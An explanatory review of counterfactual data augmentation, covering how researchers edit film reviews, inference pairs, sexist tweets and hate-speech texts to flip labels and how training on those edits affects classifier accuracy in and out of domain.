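# Counterfactual data augmentation for hate speech, sexism and fact-verification classifiers

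## What is counterfactual augmentation, and what did it first show for sentiment and inference?

Counterfactual data augmentation prepares training data for text classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into fixed categories. A person rewrites a labeled text just enough that a different label becomes correct. For example, to turn a positive film review negative, they might change praise for the acting into criticism and leave the rest as it was. The classifier then trains on both the collected text, called the original example, and the rewritten version, called the edited example. Researchers call the resulting data counterfactually augmented data, or CAD.

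Counterfactual augmentation addresses a known weakness of classifiers trained on labelled text, which learn whatever correlates with the label in the training set, even by accident. In one collection of film reviews, the word "horror" correlates with negative reviews, although it names a genre and expresses no opinion. Such a cue is a spurious feature, meaning that it accompanies the label in one dataset without making the label true. A core feature is a cue taken to express what is being measured, as "excellent" expresses approval.

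Researchers disagree about which words count as spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry information about the label. On their view even "amazing" is spurious in a film review, because a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically. They also worked out why collecting more text does not help. Suppose a person draws texts from a perfectly balanced pool and, whenever a certain word appears with the unexpected label, rejects the text with probability r and draws again. Among the collected texts that contain the word, the share with the expected label approaches 1/(2 − r), which is one half if r is 0 and two thirds if r is 0.5. This limit does not depend on the number of texts, so a bigger sample drawn the same way has the same bias.

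### Tasks, classifiers and measures

Sentiment analysis classifies a text as positive or negative. Natural language inference determines whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Sexism detection identifies posts that demean people because of their sex, and hate speech detection identifies posts that attack people because of a group they belong to. Fact verification determines whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. It resembles inference, with the evidence as the premise. Its counterpart to an edited example is the contrastive evidence pair, which consists of two nearly identical evidence sentences, only one of which supports the claim.

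This work repeatedly uses two kinds of classifier, logistic regression on word counts and BERT. Logistic regression gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text and turns the sum into a probability. A correction called TF-IDF usually discounts words found in many texts. Anyone can read the weights to see which words drive the predictions. BERT is a neural network already trained on a large amount of general text, and fine-tuning continues its training on the labelled examples of one task. It represents each word in its context, which makes it more accurate than logistic regression but much harder to inspect. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) used both kinds, with about 5,000 parameters in its logistic regressions for sexism and 110 million in BERT.

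Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is an adequate score when the labels are balanced but misleads when harmful texts are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 posts are hateful and a classifier labels every post harmless. Its accuracy is 90%. Its false positive rate (the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags) is zero, but its false negative rate (the share of hateful posts it misses) is 100%. The F1 score, which makes this failure visible, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of texts deserving a label that get it). F1 is 0 for the hateful class and about 0.95 for the harmless class, so macro F1, the plain average over the classes, is about 0.47.

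Test scores depend partly on where the test data come from. In-domain test data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-domain data come from a different one. A spurious feature helps in-domain, where the test set contains the same accidental pattern, and tends to fail elsewhere. Edited examples also enlarge the training set, and more data usually helps. To control for this, Sen and colleagues replaced some of the original examples with edited ones and kept the total the same.

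### Why a pair of texts cancels a spurious word

For example, in the sexism data that Sen and colleagues used, "Females should not commentate on sport" is labelled sexist, and the edited version, "AI should not commentate on sport", is labelled not sexist. All the words the two sentences share, such as "sport" and "commentate", now occur once under each label.

The effect can be calculated exactly with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies under the two labels. Words that the pair shares, such as "sport", have a ratio of 1 and a score of 0, so the classifier learns only from the two words that differ. "Females" occurs once under the sexist label and never under the other. With the usual correction of adding one to every count, its ratio is 2 and its score is about 0.69 towards sexist, while "AI" gets the same score in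 the opposite direction.

The same arithmetic works on a whole dataset. Suppose "sport" occurs in 30 sexist posts and 10 harmless ones, so it predicts sexism. If editors rewrite all 40 posts to reverse their labels but keep the word, the originals and edits together contain it in 40 sexist and 40 harmless posts. Real datasets are less balanced. Those for sexism contain edits only from sexist to not sexist, and edited posts made up a quarter of the training mixture used by Sen and colleagues. In their logistic regression, the weight of "football" fell from 2.98 to 1.25, but it was still among the 20 words that counted most towards sexism. The weight of "women" rose from 3.67 to 6.08.

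That second number also follows from the pair. The editor changed a gender word, so the classifier learns that gender words make a post sexist. Sen and colleagues count gender words as core features of sexism and call an edit to them construct-driven, because it changes words tied directly to what the classifier detects. A construct-agnostic edit uses a general device instead, such as a negation or a hedge. Treating gender words as core features is disputable, since a woman who reports sexism uses them too.

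Cancellation also applies equally to accidental words and to meaningful words that the editor happened to leave alone. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a picture caption about two children eating pizza. An editor turns a true hypothesis into a false one by changing "eating" to "drinking". The editor could equally have changed "two" to "three", but a Naive Bayes model trained on this pair gives "two" no weight.

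Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe the idea in causal terms. In their toy model, a hidden common cause produces two features, only one of which determines the label. If that decisive feature is measured exactly, a linear regression gives the irrelevant one a weight of zero. If it is measured with some error, the irrelevant feature gains weight because it carries information about the common cause, and so about the decisive feature. They argue that a neural network trained on a limited sample is in a similar position because it represents the meaningful words imperfectly. Editing a text resembles setting the decisive feature by hand, which breaks its association with everything else.

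They tested this by replacing words with random ones. Before the replacements, a linear classifier of film reviews was 87.8% accurate on IMDb reviews and 79.9% accurate on Yelp reviews of local businesses. Random words in the passages that people had marked as the reason for the label lowered accuracy by about 11% on IMDb and 28.7% on Yelp. Random words everywhere else lowered IMDb accuracy by about 10% but raised out-of-domain accuracy by 1.5%. For inference, out-of-domain accuracy fell in both cases, by 21.3 to 31.5% with random words inside the marked passages and by 2.3 to 5.5% with random words outside them. The authors call the analysis speculative.

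### The first experiment: film reviews

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) is the starting point for all this work. The researchers discarded the longest fifth of a collection of IMDb reviews, drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to edit them. Workers had to make the opposite label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review. The researchers read every result, rejected about 2%, and kept one edited version per review at random, which left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

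Workers reversed the sentiment of reviews in many ways. One changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another turned a "fantastic" world into one that was "supposed to be fantastic", and a third put scare quotes around the praise. When two workers edited the same review, the positions both changed averaged 25.5% of those that either changed. This overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. So there is usually more than one possible minimal edit, and which words keep their weight in a classifier trained on the edits depends partly on who made them.

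The table gives percent accuracy for a support vector machine (SVM), a Bi-LSTM and BERT, three of the five models. The SVM, like logistic regression, uses word weights. The Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network, was trained from scratch.

| Training data | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | Bi-LSTM, original test | Bi-LSTM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
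| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

An SVM trained only on originals does no better than chance on the edited reviews, and one trained only on edited reviews does little better on the originals. BERT loses much less in both directions. The fair comparison for the combined set is 3,400 original reviews, which is the same amount of training data. With the combined set, the SVM scores 1.4 points lower on the original test and BERT 1.7 lower, while the Bi-LSTM scores 1.1 higher. All three improve on the edited test, the SVM and Bi-LSTM by more than 30 points.

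The edited test set, however, favors models trained on edited text. The same pool of workers wrote both under the same instructions, and a model could learn their habits. BERT could tell original from edited reviews 77.3% of the time. As a harder test, Kaushik and colleagues used Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts to compare models trained on the combined set with models trained on 3,400 originals. Training on the combined set gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and one model did worse on Amazon by 0.7 points. The models with the least prior knowledge of English had the most to gain. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 4.1 on Yelp and 3.6 on Twitter, while the Bi-LSTM gained 16.8 on Amazon.

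Two further checks support the explanation by cancellation. First, the researchers deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, leaving text compatible with either label. The SVM, the Naive Bayes model and the Bi-LSTM still reached 58 to 60% on the original test by using the accidental signal in that text, while BERT fell to 49.2%, no better than chance. Second, they examined the SVM's weights. "Horror" and "romantic" were among its strongest predictors when it trained on originals alone or on edited reviews alone, but not when it trained on both.

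### The first experiment: sentence inference

For inference, the researchers sampled sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), about 1,670 of which ended up in the training set. Some workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis, once for each of the two labels the pair did not have. Others kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise. For a premise about students inside a lecture hall, changing "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field" changed the label from entailment to contradiction. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Each original pair gained four edited variants. A revision took about four minutes, compared with five for a film review, and the whole study cost $10,778 for both tasks.

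BERT's accuracy in percent on this material was as follows.

| Training data | Original pairs | Edited premise | Edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 6,600 edited | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on edited data instead of the same amount of original data lowered the score on the original test by 4.3 points. It raised the score by 20 points on pairs with an edited premise, but by only 3.5 on pairs with an edited hypothesis. Even training on half a million original pairs gave a lower score on edited premises than training on the edited data.

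The reason is a shortcut specific to tasks with two inputs. In SNLI, the wording of a hypothesis helps predict its label, so a Bi-LSTM that never saw a premise labeled 69.0% of the original test pairs correctly after training on the full corpus, and 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs. When it was trained on a mix of original and edited pairs with the same total, it reached 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. In the combined set, each original hypothesis appears with three premises and has a different label each time, so its wording alone doesn't indicate the label. Fact verification has a similar claim-only shortcut, in which a classifier predicts the verdict from the wording of the claim without using the evidence.

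### Edited texts for testing: contrast sets

Researchers also use such edits only to test models. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts, mostly the dataset's creators, to make small changes to test examples that usually change the correct answer. The variants of one test example form a contrast set. Models train only on ordinary data, because training on contrast sets could teach them new shortcuts. The main measure, contrast consistency, is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original example.

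The team built contrast sets for ten datasets, and most took one to three minutes per example. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the contrast set, with a consistency of 77.8%. Researchers who took the same kind of test scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not much harder for people. The drop was larger on some other datasets, reaching about 25 points on a reading-comprehension dataset that requires arithmetic. A low score on a contrast set shows that a model makes errors near those examples, but a high score is weaker evidence that it handles them correctly, since nobody can write every possible variant.

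Contrast sets and CAD consist of the same kind of text, but contrast sets are used to test classifiers and CAD to train them. The two are easy to confuse in studies of sexism and hate speech, because a classifier trained on edited posts will score well on other edited posts. Sen and colleagues kept edited examples out of their test sets for this reason.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton ran out-of-domain tests only for sentiment. For inference they tested on SNLI and on their own edited pairs, and later studies of inference on outside data were less encouraging. Sentiment may also be an unusually favourable case, because "awful" means much the same in a review of a film, a toaster or a restaurant, whereas a word like "women" appears in sexist posts, in complaints about those posts and in ordinary conversation. It was still unclear whether the gains on film reviews would carry over to tasks where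 the edited words name people or the text to edit is evidence.

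## How do people edit sexist and hateful text to change its label?

An editor can change the label of a sexist or hateful post by replacing the group under attack with something else, turning the attack into a compliment, negating it, or quoting it in order to object to it. Film reviews offer fewer options, since the editor turns praise into criticism or criticism into praise. Each method changes different words, which affects what a classifier can learn from the original and edited posts. Researchers have built one large set of hand-made edits for hate speech and smaller sets for sexism and for hateful messages that contain emoji.

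### Removing sexism from tweets

Editing the sexism out of a tweet requires a definition of sexism, and earlier datasets had used different ones. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, took theirs from the scales psychologists use to measure sexism, which are lists of statements that people agree or disagree with, such as "Men are better leaders than women." They collected 29 scales published between 1936 and 2015, then discarded duplicate statements and any that referred to one country, assumed a particular culture or religion, made sense only to readers of one gender or were overtly sexual. This left 764 of 941 statements, of which 536 were sexist and 228 expressed the opposite view.

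A team member with a background in social psychology sorted the 91 sexist statements from seven of the scales into four categories. The statements either prescribe how women or men should behave, describe supposed differences between the sexes, admit that inequality exists and defend it, or deny that it exists and reject feminism. As a check, crowdworkers sorted the same statements. At least three out of five chose the same category for 78 of them, and 63 of those choices matched the team's. The matches covered almost all the statements on expected behaviour and supposed differences, but only about half of the few on inequality.

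Sexism scales measure opinions, but a tweet can be sexist without expressing one, for example by calling a woman a degrading name. The codebook therefore has separate codes for phrasing: uncivil and sexist, uncivil but not sexist, and civil. A text counts as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is sexist.

Five crowdworkers then labelled each scale statement and each tweet in samples from four collections, and the majority vote set the label. They agreed fairly well about content (Randolph's kappa of 0.62) and better about phrasing (0.82), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the number of texts at each step.

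| Source | Texts labelled | Found sexist | Sexist texts edited | Edits made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets earlier labelled as benevolent sexism | 678 | 183 | 183 | 396 |
| Tweets earlier labelled as sexist, mostly hostile | 678 | 278 | 275 | 567 |
| Tweets earlier labelled neither sexist nor racist | 678 | 8 | 8 | 21 |
| Tweets found by searching for "call me sexist, but" | 1,280 | 773 | 765 | 1,134 |
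| Scale statements | 764 | 536 | 72 | 129 |
| Total | 4,078 | 1,778 | 1,303 | 2,247 |

Benevolent sexism flatters women as pure or in need of protection, while hostile sexism attacks them. Earlier researchers had labelled tweets as one or the other, but only 27% of the benevolent sample and 41% of the hostile sample counted as sexist under the new codebook. One tweet from the hostile set, for example, wished that a female television host would get hit by a bus, which is abusive but does not attack her for her sex.

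The editing was a separate task on Mechanical Turk, which also supplied the editors of the film reviews. Workers had to be in the United States, have a long record of approved work and have labelled at least four of five test sentences correctly. They earned 20 cents per edit. Each worker saw a sexist text, the category most labellers had chosen for it, and whether its content or its phrasing had made it sexist. The worker had to make the text no longer sexist and keep it coherent, changing only the words necessary.

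The instructions allowed quite different edits. For "women are usually not as smart as men", the team suggested both "women are usually as smart as men", which denies the claim, and "women are usually not as tall as men", which changes the comparison to height. Both edits keep "women" and "men", so those words don't distinguish the sexist version from the non-sexist one. By contrast, changing "Females" to "AI" in the sport example made the gender word a sign of sexism. Edits that follow the same instructions can therefore push a classifier towards or away from associating a gender word with sexism.

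Crowdworkers also labelled the edited texts, with a kappa of 0.86 for content and 0.96 for phrasing. The team discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist.

Samory and colleagues wanted hard cases for testing existing classifiers, and all their edits turn sexist text into non-sexist text. Edited text therefore always has the non-sexist label, so a classifier can learn to treat the editors' habits, such as a favorite replacement word, as signs that a text is harmless. The team tried to prevent this by letting edits make up only half of the non-sexist training examples. That weakens the signal but does not remove it, since the habits still occur only under the non-sexist label.

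### Writing and editing hate in both directions

In the hate speech study *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators wrote both the original texts and the edits. Two specialists in online hate oversaw the 20 annotators, who worked between September 2020 and January 2021. Annotators counted a text as hateful if it abused people for a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion or gender, and they could choose from a list of target groups. The definition excluded attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals. From the second round on, annotators also recorded the target and the type of hate: explicit derogation, subtler animosity, threats, dehumanization, or support for hateful people and causes.

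The work ran in four rounds. In each round, annotators wrote texts, immediately saw how a classifier labelled them, and tried to find ones it got wrong. The first classifier was trained on 11 existing datasets with 468,928 entries in total. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the new texts, and the annotators used it in the next round. The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last.

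The instructions changed as problems appeared. For the second round, the researchers gave annotators ten tactics for writing hateful texts, such as using warm words like "love" in an attack, and twelve for harmless ones, such as using "black" to describe a cat. Some annotators wrote unrealistic sentences to fit the tactics, and others wrote templates in which only the name of the group changed. The researchers banned templates because a classifier learns them too easily. In the last two rounds, the annotators took ideas from real hateful websites and substantially reworked what they found.

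Edits entered in the second round and made up half of every round from then on. That comes to about 15,000 of the 41,255 entries. The editors saw no response from the classifier, so the originals probe the classifier's weaknesses, while the edits only have to cross the line between the two labels. The editors had four instructions:

- The edited text had to be realistic.
- It had to fit its new label, and its type of hate if it had one, beyond doubt.
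- The edits as a whole had to vary in their targets, their types of hate and the way editors made the change.
- Within these limits, the edit had to change as little as possible.

The other three requirements take priority over minimal change here. Editors commonly replaced "black people" with "the local council" as the target of an attack, praised a group instead of insulting it, negated the attack ("Muslims are not a threat to the UK"), or quoted a hateful statement to comment on it.

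The hate speech edits go in both directions, unlike the sexism edits. Sen and colleagues, who later used the dataset, counted 5,096 edits in their training portion that made a text hateful and 5,852 that made one harmless. An editor's habits therefore appear under both labels, which removes the weakness of editing in only one direction.

Another annotator checked each edit, and the specialists reviewed every edit that the checker doubted. Even so, 18 edits did not change the label. The researchers found them only after finishing the paper and left them in the dataset.

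The habits of individual writers were a bigger problem. When the researchers tested a classifier on text by annotators whose work was not in its training data, its performance dropped substantially. They then took about half of each test set from such annotators.

### Edits to a single emoji

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Hatemoji*, continued this work with messages containing emoji, which existing classifiers handled badly. Over three weeks, ten annotators wrote texts with at least one emoji to fool a classifier, then edited every text to reverse its label. They could replace the emoji and keep the words, or keep the emoji and change as few words as possible. The dataset has 5,912 entries, half of them edits.

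Adding an emoji can change a text's label without any edit to the words. "My new manager is a woman" is neutral, but adding a disgust emoji at the end makes it hateful. This example comes from a separate test suite that the same researchers built from templates, with 2,126 original cases and 1,804 variants. Some variants replace the group with something that needs no protection ("I hate accountants", "I hate pizza"), and others reverse the sentiment, such as by changing "kill" to "respect". A third set removes the emoji or spells it out as a word. Most variants without an emoji keep their label, so they don't count as edited examples in CAD.

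Two more annotators labelled each edit in the training dataset, and an expert settled disagreements. Agreement was high in every round, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.91 for the originals and 0.91 to 0.94 for the edits. The researchers dropped 39 edits during these checks. In 75 of the remaining pairs, the majority still gave both versions the same label.

### Which words the editors changed

Annotators chose for themselves how to change a label, so researchers have to infer their methods from the texts. Sen and colleagues did this automatically for the film reviews, the sexist texts and the hate speech dataset from Vidgen's team. A program compared each original with its edited version, listed the words the editor had added or deleted, and looked them up in five word lists. The lists cover affect (positive and negative words), gender, identity (names and hateful terms for groups), negation, and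 hedges (words that weaken a claim).

Construct-driven edits change affect words for sentiment, gender words for sexism and identity words for hate speech. All other edits are construct-agnostic, including one that changes an affect word in a sexist tweet. The table shows the share of edits that change words from each list, with the construct-driven share in bold. An edit can change words from several lists, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

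| Task | Affect | Gender | Identity | Negation | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | **98%** | 11% | 3% | 75% | 39% |
| Sexism | 18% | **79%** | 15% | 10% | 1% |
| Hate speech | 55% | 21% | **23%** | 16% | 13% |

In the sexism data, four edits in five add or remove a gender word. The task probably encouraged this, since the quickest way to stop a tweet from being sexist is to make it about something other than women. The hate speech editors more often kept the group and changed what the text says about it. Of their edits, 55% involve an affect word and only 23% involve an identity word. They were instructed to vary their methods, while the sexism editors were not. The two datasets therefore differ in how the texts were edited as well as in subject, and a classifier trained on the sexism edits sees much less varied changes.

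Film-review edits also touch more of the five lists, 2.3 on average compared with 1.2 for sexism and 1.3 for hate speech, largely because the reviews are longer. A film review runs to many sentences, and an editor has to change praise wherever it occurs, while the other texts are tweets or single sentences. Longer edits have more chances to include a "not", so the high share of negation in film reviews (75%) does not show that their editors prefer negation.

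Sen and colleagues checked 100 random pairs from all three tasks by hand and found that the program had labelled 89 correctly. It missed misspelled slurs and some inventive ways of distancing the writer from an insult, such as presenting it as graffiti the writer had seen and disliked. Both errors are more likely in hate speech than in the other tasks, because misspelling was one of the tactics that Vidgen's team handed out and quotation was a common way to make hateful text harmless. The 89% may therefore overstate the program's accuracy on hate speech.

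The boundary between the types is also less clear than the table suggests. Women were the second most frequent target in the hate speech data, with 2,192 entries. Replacing "women" in a hateful sentence removes the target just as replacing "immigrants" does, but the program counts it as a gender edit, which the typology treats as construct-agnostic for hate speech. If every gender edit changed the target and none overlapped with the identity edits, 44% of the edits would change the target instead of 23%. The true share probably lies between these figures. When Sen and colleagues trained classifiers separately on construct-driven and construct-agnostic edits, the type of edit mattered more for sexism than for hate speech, and this unclear boundary may be one reason.

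### Why these labels are harder to flip than sentiment

Edits meant to reverse sexism or hate labels fail about as often as edits meant to reverse sentiment. Researchers rejected about 2% of the edits to film reviews, close to the 2.3% for sexism. In the emoji data, 75 of 2,956 pairs (2.5%) kept the same label, and in the larger hate speech data only 18 edits are known to have failed. These counts come from different checks, so small differences between them mean little. The difficulty is that tweets about women often have less stable labels than film reviews, even before anyone edits them.

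Disagreement among annotators shows this most directly. Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement on the original texts with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.815 in the second round, when annotators wrote from their own imagination, and fell to 0.55 and 0.52 in the two rounds that drew on real hateful websites. Over the same rounds, animosity, the subtle type of hate that people tend to disagree about more, grew from 15% to 29% of the hateful entries. Agreement in the two later rounds was still no worse than in some other datasets of online abuse, but it was low enough that many edits reverse a label that one annotator in the project might have disputed.

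The edited texts look more clear-cut than their originals. In the sexism data, at least three of the five labellers chose the same content code for 81% of the originals and for 96.5% of the edits. Part of this gap arises because labellers had to choose among four kinds of sexism for a sexist tweet, while almost all the edits belonged under the single code "not sexist". The rest may arise because editors who are told to remove the sexism write plainly inoffensive sentences. Real posts that are almost sexist are rarely so clear-cut, so training on these pairs gives a classifier few examples of the doubtful cases that moderators have to decide.

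Datasets also define hate and sexism differently, so an edit that reverses the label in one can fail in another. If an editor changes the target of an insult from women to men, the text is no longer hateful under the rules of Vidgen's team, which exclude men as a target. It is still sexist under the sexism codebook, which covers attacks on anyone for their sex. Sentiment labels don't have this problem, because researchers agree that a complaint about the acting is negative.

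Editors can change a remark's words but not its context, such as who is speaking. Samory and colleagues list several factors that research has found to affect whether people see a remark as sexist, including the genders of the speaker and recipient, how well they know each other, and what the speaker seems to intend. Their labellers saw only the text, and could choose the code "can't tell without context" but could not look the context up.

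In a pilot study, labellers who saw the opening "call me sexist, but" were more likely to judge the rest of the tweet sexist, apparently because they read it as a confession. Samory and colleagues therefore removed the phrase before the tweets were labelled. This made the labels more consistent, but it also removed context that readers on Twitter would have seen. They argue that sexism doesn't depend entirely on context, because the crowdworkers' majority label matched the psychological scales on 743 of the 764 scale statements (97%). But psychologists write scale statements to express one opinion plainly, while tweets often contain jokes, quotations and sarcasm, so the figure is weak evidence about the harder cases. Even among the scale statements, most of the 21 disagreements concerned benevolent sexism or sexism against men.

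The third difficulty, which Sen and colleagues note, is that the method assumes two labels and has editors flip one into the other, while sexism and hate have many sides. A tweet can be sexist for its opinion, its wording or both, so an editor who removes an insulting word may leave a sexist opinion behind. Editors have even more choices when they make a harmless text hateful. A sentence about immigrants could become a threat, a dehumanizing comparison or a sly joke, and the edited example will represent only the one the editor thought of. The researchers suggest comparing each category separately with all the others. Editors would then write several versions of each text, as with the inference data, and for hate speech most of those versions would be hateful.

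Editing hateful text may be harder on annotators than editing film reviews, because they have to read abuse and, in the two-way datasets, also write it, sometimes about a group they belong to. Of the 20 annotators in Vidgen's team, 55% had been targets of online abuse, as had 7 of the 11 people who worked on Kirk and colleagues' emoji data. Both teams paid £16 an hour and held daily meetings, and Kirk and colleagues also provided mental health support. Samory's crowdworkers only had to write harmless text. They were warned about offensive language before they began and were paid by the piece.

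Protecting annotators also limits how many a project can have. Vidgen and colleagues say they kept their team small because of the cost of training people properly and looking after their welfare, and they acknowledge that a small team raises the risk of bias. Kirk and colleagues add that people who invent hateful text for weeks can run out of ideas and start producing simple or unrealistic examples. Their annotators began with substitutions, such as an emoji in place of a group's name, and had moved on to irony and mockery by the third week, when the classifier had learned the earlier tricks.

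## Do sexism and hate speech classifiers trained on edited text work better on new data?

Training on a mixture of original and edited posts helps classifiers recognize sexism in posts from another source. The gain is smaller for hate speech, and scores on posts from the original source fall for both tasks. The best evidence comes from Sen and colleagues, who kept the amount of training data constant and left edited text out of the tests. Other projects reported larger improvements, but they tested classifiers on text similar to the training edits or changed several things about the training data at once.

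### Sexism classifiers on edited tweets

Samory and colleagues used their edits both to test sexism classifiers and to train them. They worked with several collections, each balanced between sexist and non-sexist texts. One held older tweets that other researchers had labelled, another held the "call me sexist, but" tweets, and a combined collection held both sets of tweets and the statements from the psychological scales. For each collection they built two training sets of the same size. One contained only originals, and in the other, edits replaced half of the non-sexist originals and so made up a quarter of that set.

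They also built two test sets for each collection. The original test set contained no edits. In the edited test set, every non-sexist text was an edit and every sexist text was an original. The researchers trained logistic regression, BERT and a convolutional neural network, which looks for short sequences of words. They repeated the random split into training and test data five times.

Logistic regression trained on the older tweets scored about 90% F1 on the original test and below 70% on the edited one. Scores dropped similarly for the other classifiers and datasets. When the training data included edits, scores on the edited test were as high as on the original test or higher. On the original test, classifiers trained with edits did slightly better than those trained without them, but the differences were within the margin of error.

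The 90% is also less impressive because a rule that marks a text as sexist whenever it contains a gender word reached a macro F1 of 73% on the older tweets with their earlier labels. The sexist and non-sexist tweets in that collection dealt with different subjects, so a few words were enough to separate them. The toxicity score from Perspective, a widely used commercial moderation tool, did worst on every collection of tweets, because it responds to aggressive wording and much sexism is neutral or even friendly in tone.

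### What the editors' style may contribute

Some of the recovery on the edited test may come from classifiers detecting the editors' writing style rather than sexism. All the non-sexist texts in that test are edits and all the sexist ones are originals, so a classifier that could recognize edited text would label every item correctly. The training data contain the same cue, since all the edits there are non-sexist, and BERT could often recognize edited text among the film reviews.

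In the training mixture, however, two in three unedited texts are sexist. A classifier that relied on style alone would therefore label every text in the original test sexist and get a macro F1 of 33%. The actual classifiers kept their scores on the original test, so they learned more than style. But a classifier could classify unedited tweets by their subject, as before, and edited tweets by their style. It would then do well on both tests without recognizing sexism any better.

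Samory and colleagues argue that the edits gave the classifiers harder and more informative examples. In partial support, they report that classifiers trained with edits caught 1 to 10% more of the sexist originals, depending on the dataset. That result also fits the style explanation. A classifier that detects editing learns that unedited text is usually sexist, so it labels more unedited tweets as sexist, including more of those that are.

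The psychological scales provide a better test, because psychologists wrote the statements long before anyone edited tweets. BERT trained on the combined collection reached a macro F1 of 0.63 on the scale statements when the training data included edits and 0.60 when it did not. The best classifier trained on the scale statements themselves scored 0.72. The three-point gain from edits is small, and the test is not fully independent, since the combined collection includes scale statements. BERT trained on this collection with edits also had the best average over all the study's tests, but that average includes tests on edited text, where training on edits has a built-in advantage.

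BERT made more mistakes on messages that the labellers had disagreed about, on benevolent sexism, and on statements that defend inequality. Training on edited messages helped BERT with one group of hard cases, telling sexist insults from insults that have nothing to do with sex. This fits the way the edits were made, since an editor who removes the sexism from an insult may leave the rudeness in place.

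### Equal training size and no edits in the tests

Sen and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the sexism edits, designed an experiment that avoids most of these problems. They compared classifiers trained on only originals with classifiers trained on a mixture of originals and edits of the same size. For sexism, the mixture was half sexist originals, a quarter non-sexist originals and a quarter edits. For hate speech, it was half originals and half edits from the dataset by Vidgen's team. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

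The in-domain tests used held-out original texts. For the out-of-domain sexism test, the researchers used only the English posts from EXIST, a 2021 competition on detecting sexism in social networks, because their training data were in English. For hate speech, they used 3,000 tweets from a 2019 competition on hate against immigrants and women, of which 1,260 were hateful. The table gives macro F1.

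| Task and classifier | In-domain, originals only | In-domain, with edits | Out-of-domain, originals only | Out-of-domain, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Training with edited text raised every out-of-domain score and lowered every in-domain score. The out-of-domain gains ranged from 3 points for BERT on hate speech to 10 points for BERT on sexism. Logistic regression trained on the original text scored near chance on out-of-domain data (a macro F1 of roughly 0.5), and training with edits raised it only slightly above that.

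BERT's gain on sexism came entirely from the sexist class. Its F1 on the outside data rose from 0.42 to 0.62 for sexist posts and stayed at about 0.70 for non-sexist ones. The non-sexist figure is inferred from the table's macro F1, which is the average of the two classes. For hate speech, BERT improved on both classes, with F1 rising from 0.58 to 0.62 for hateful tweets and from about 0.68 to 0.70 for harmless ones.

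The researchers used McNemar's test, which considers the texts that only one of two classifiers labels correctly, to check whether the differences were due to chance. All the differences in the table were significant at the 1% level except the one for logistic regression on in-domain sexism. A significant difference is unlikely to be due to which posts were in the test set, but the same gain may not appear on other datasets, and the experiment has only one outside dataset for each task.

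The in-domain losses are large for hate speech, where logistic regression fell by 20 points. Sen and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on originals pick up patterns specific to the dataset, which the in-domain test set shares. BERT's scores support this, since it reached 0.98 on original texts from the hate speech dataset but only 0.63 on tweets from elsewhere. Editing in both directions weakens these patterns, which lowers accuracy on text from the same source but improves it somewhat on text from new sources. Even with edits, BERT scored only 0.66 on outside data for both tasks, far below its in-domain scores.

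### A second group's test of the sexism edits

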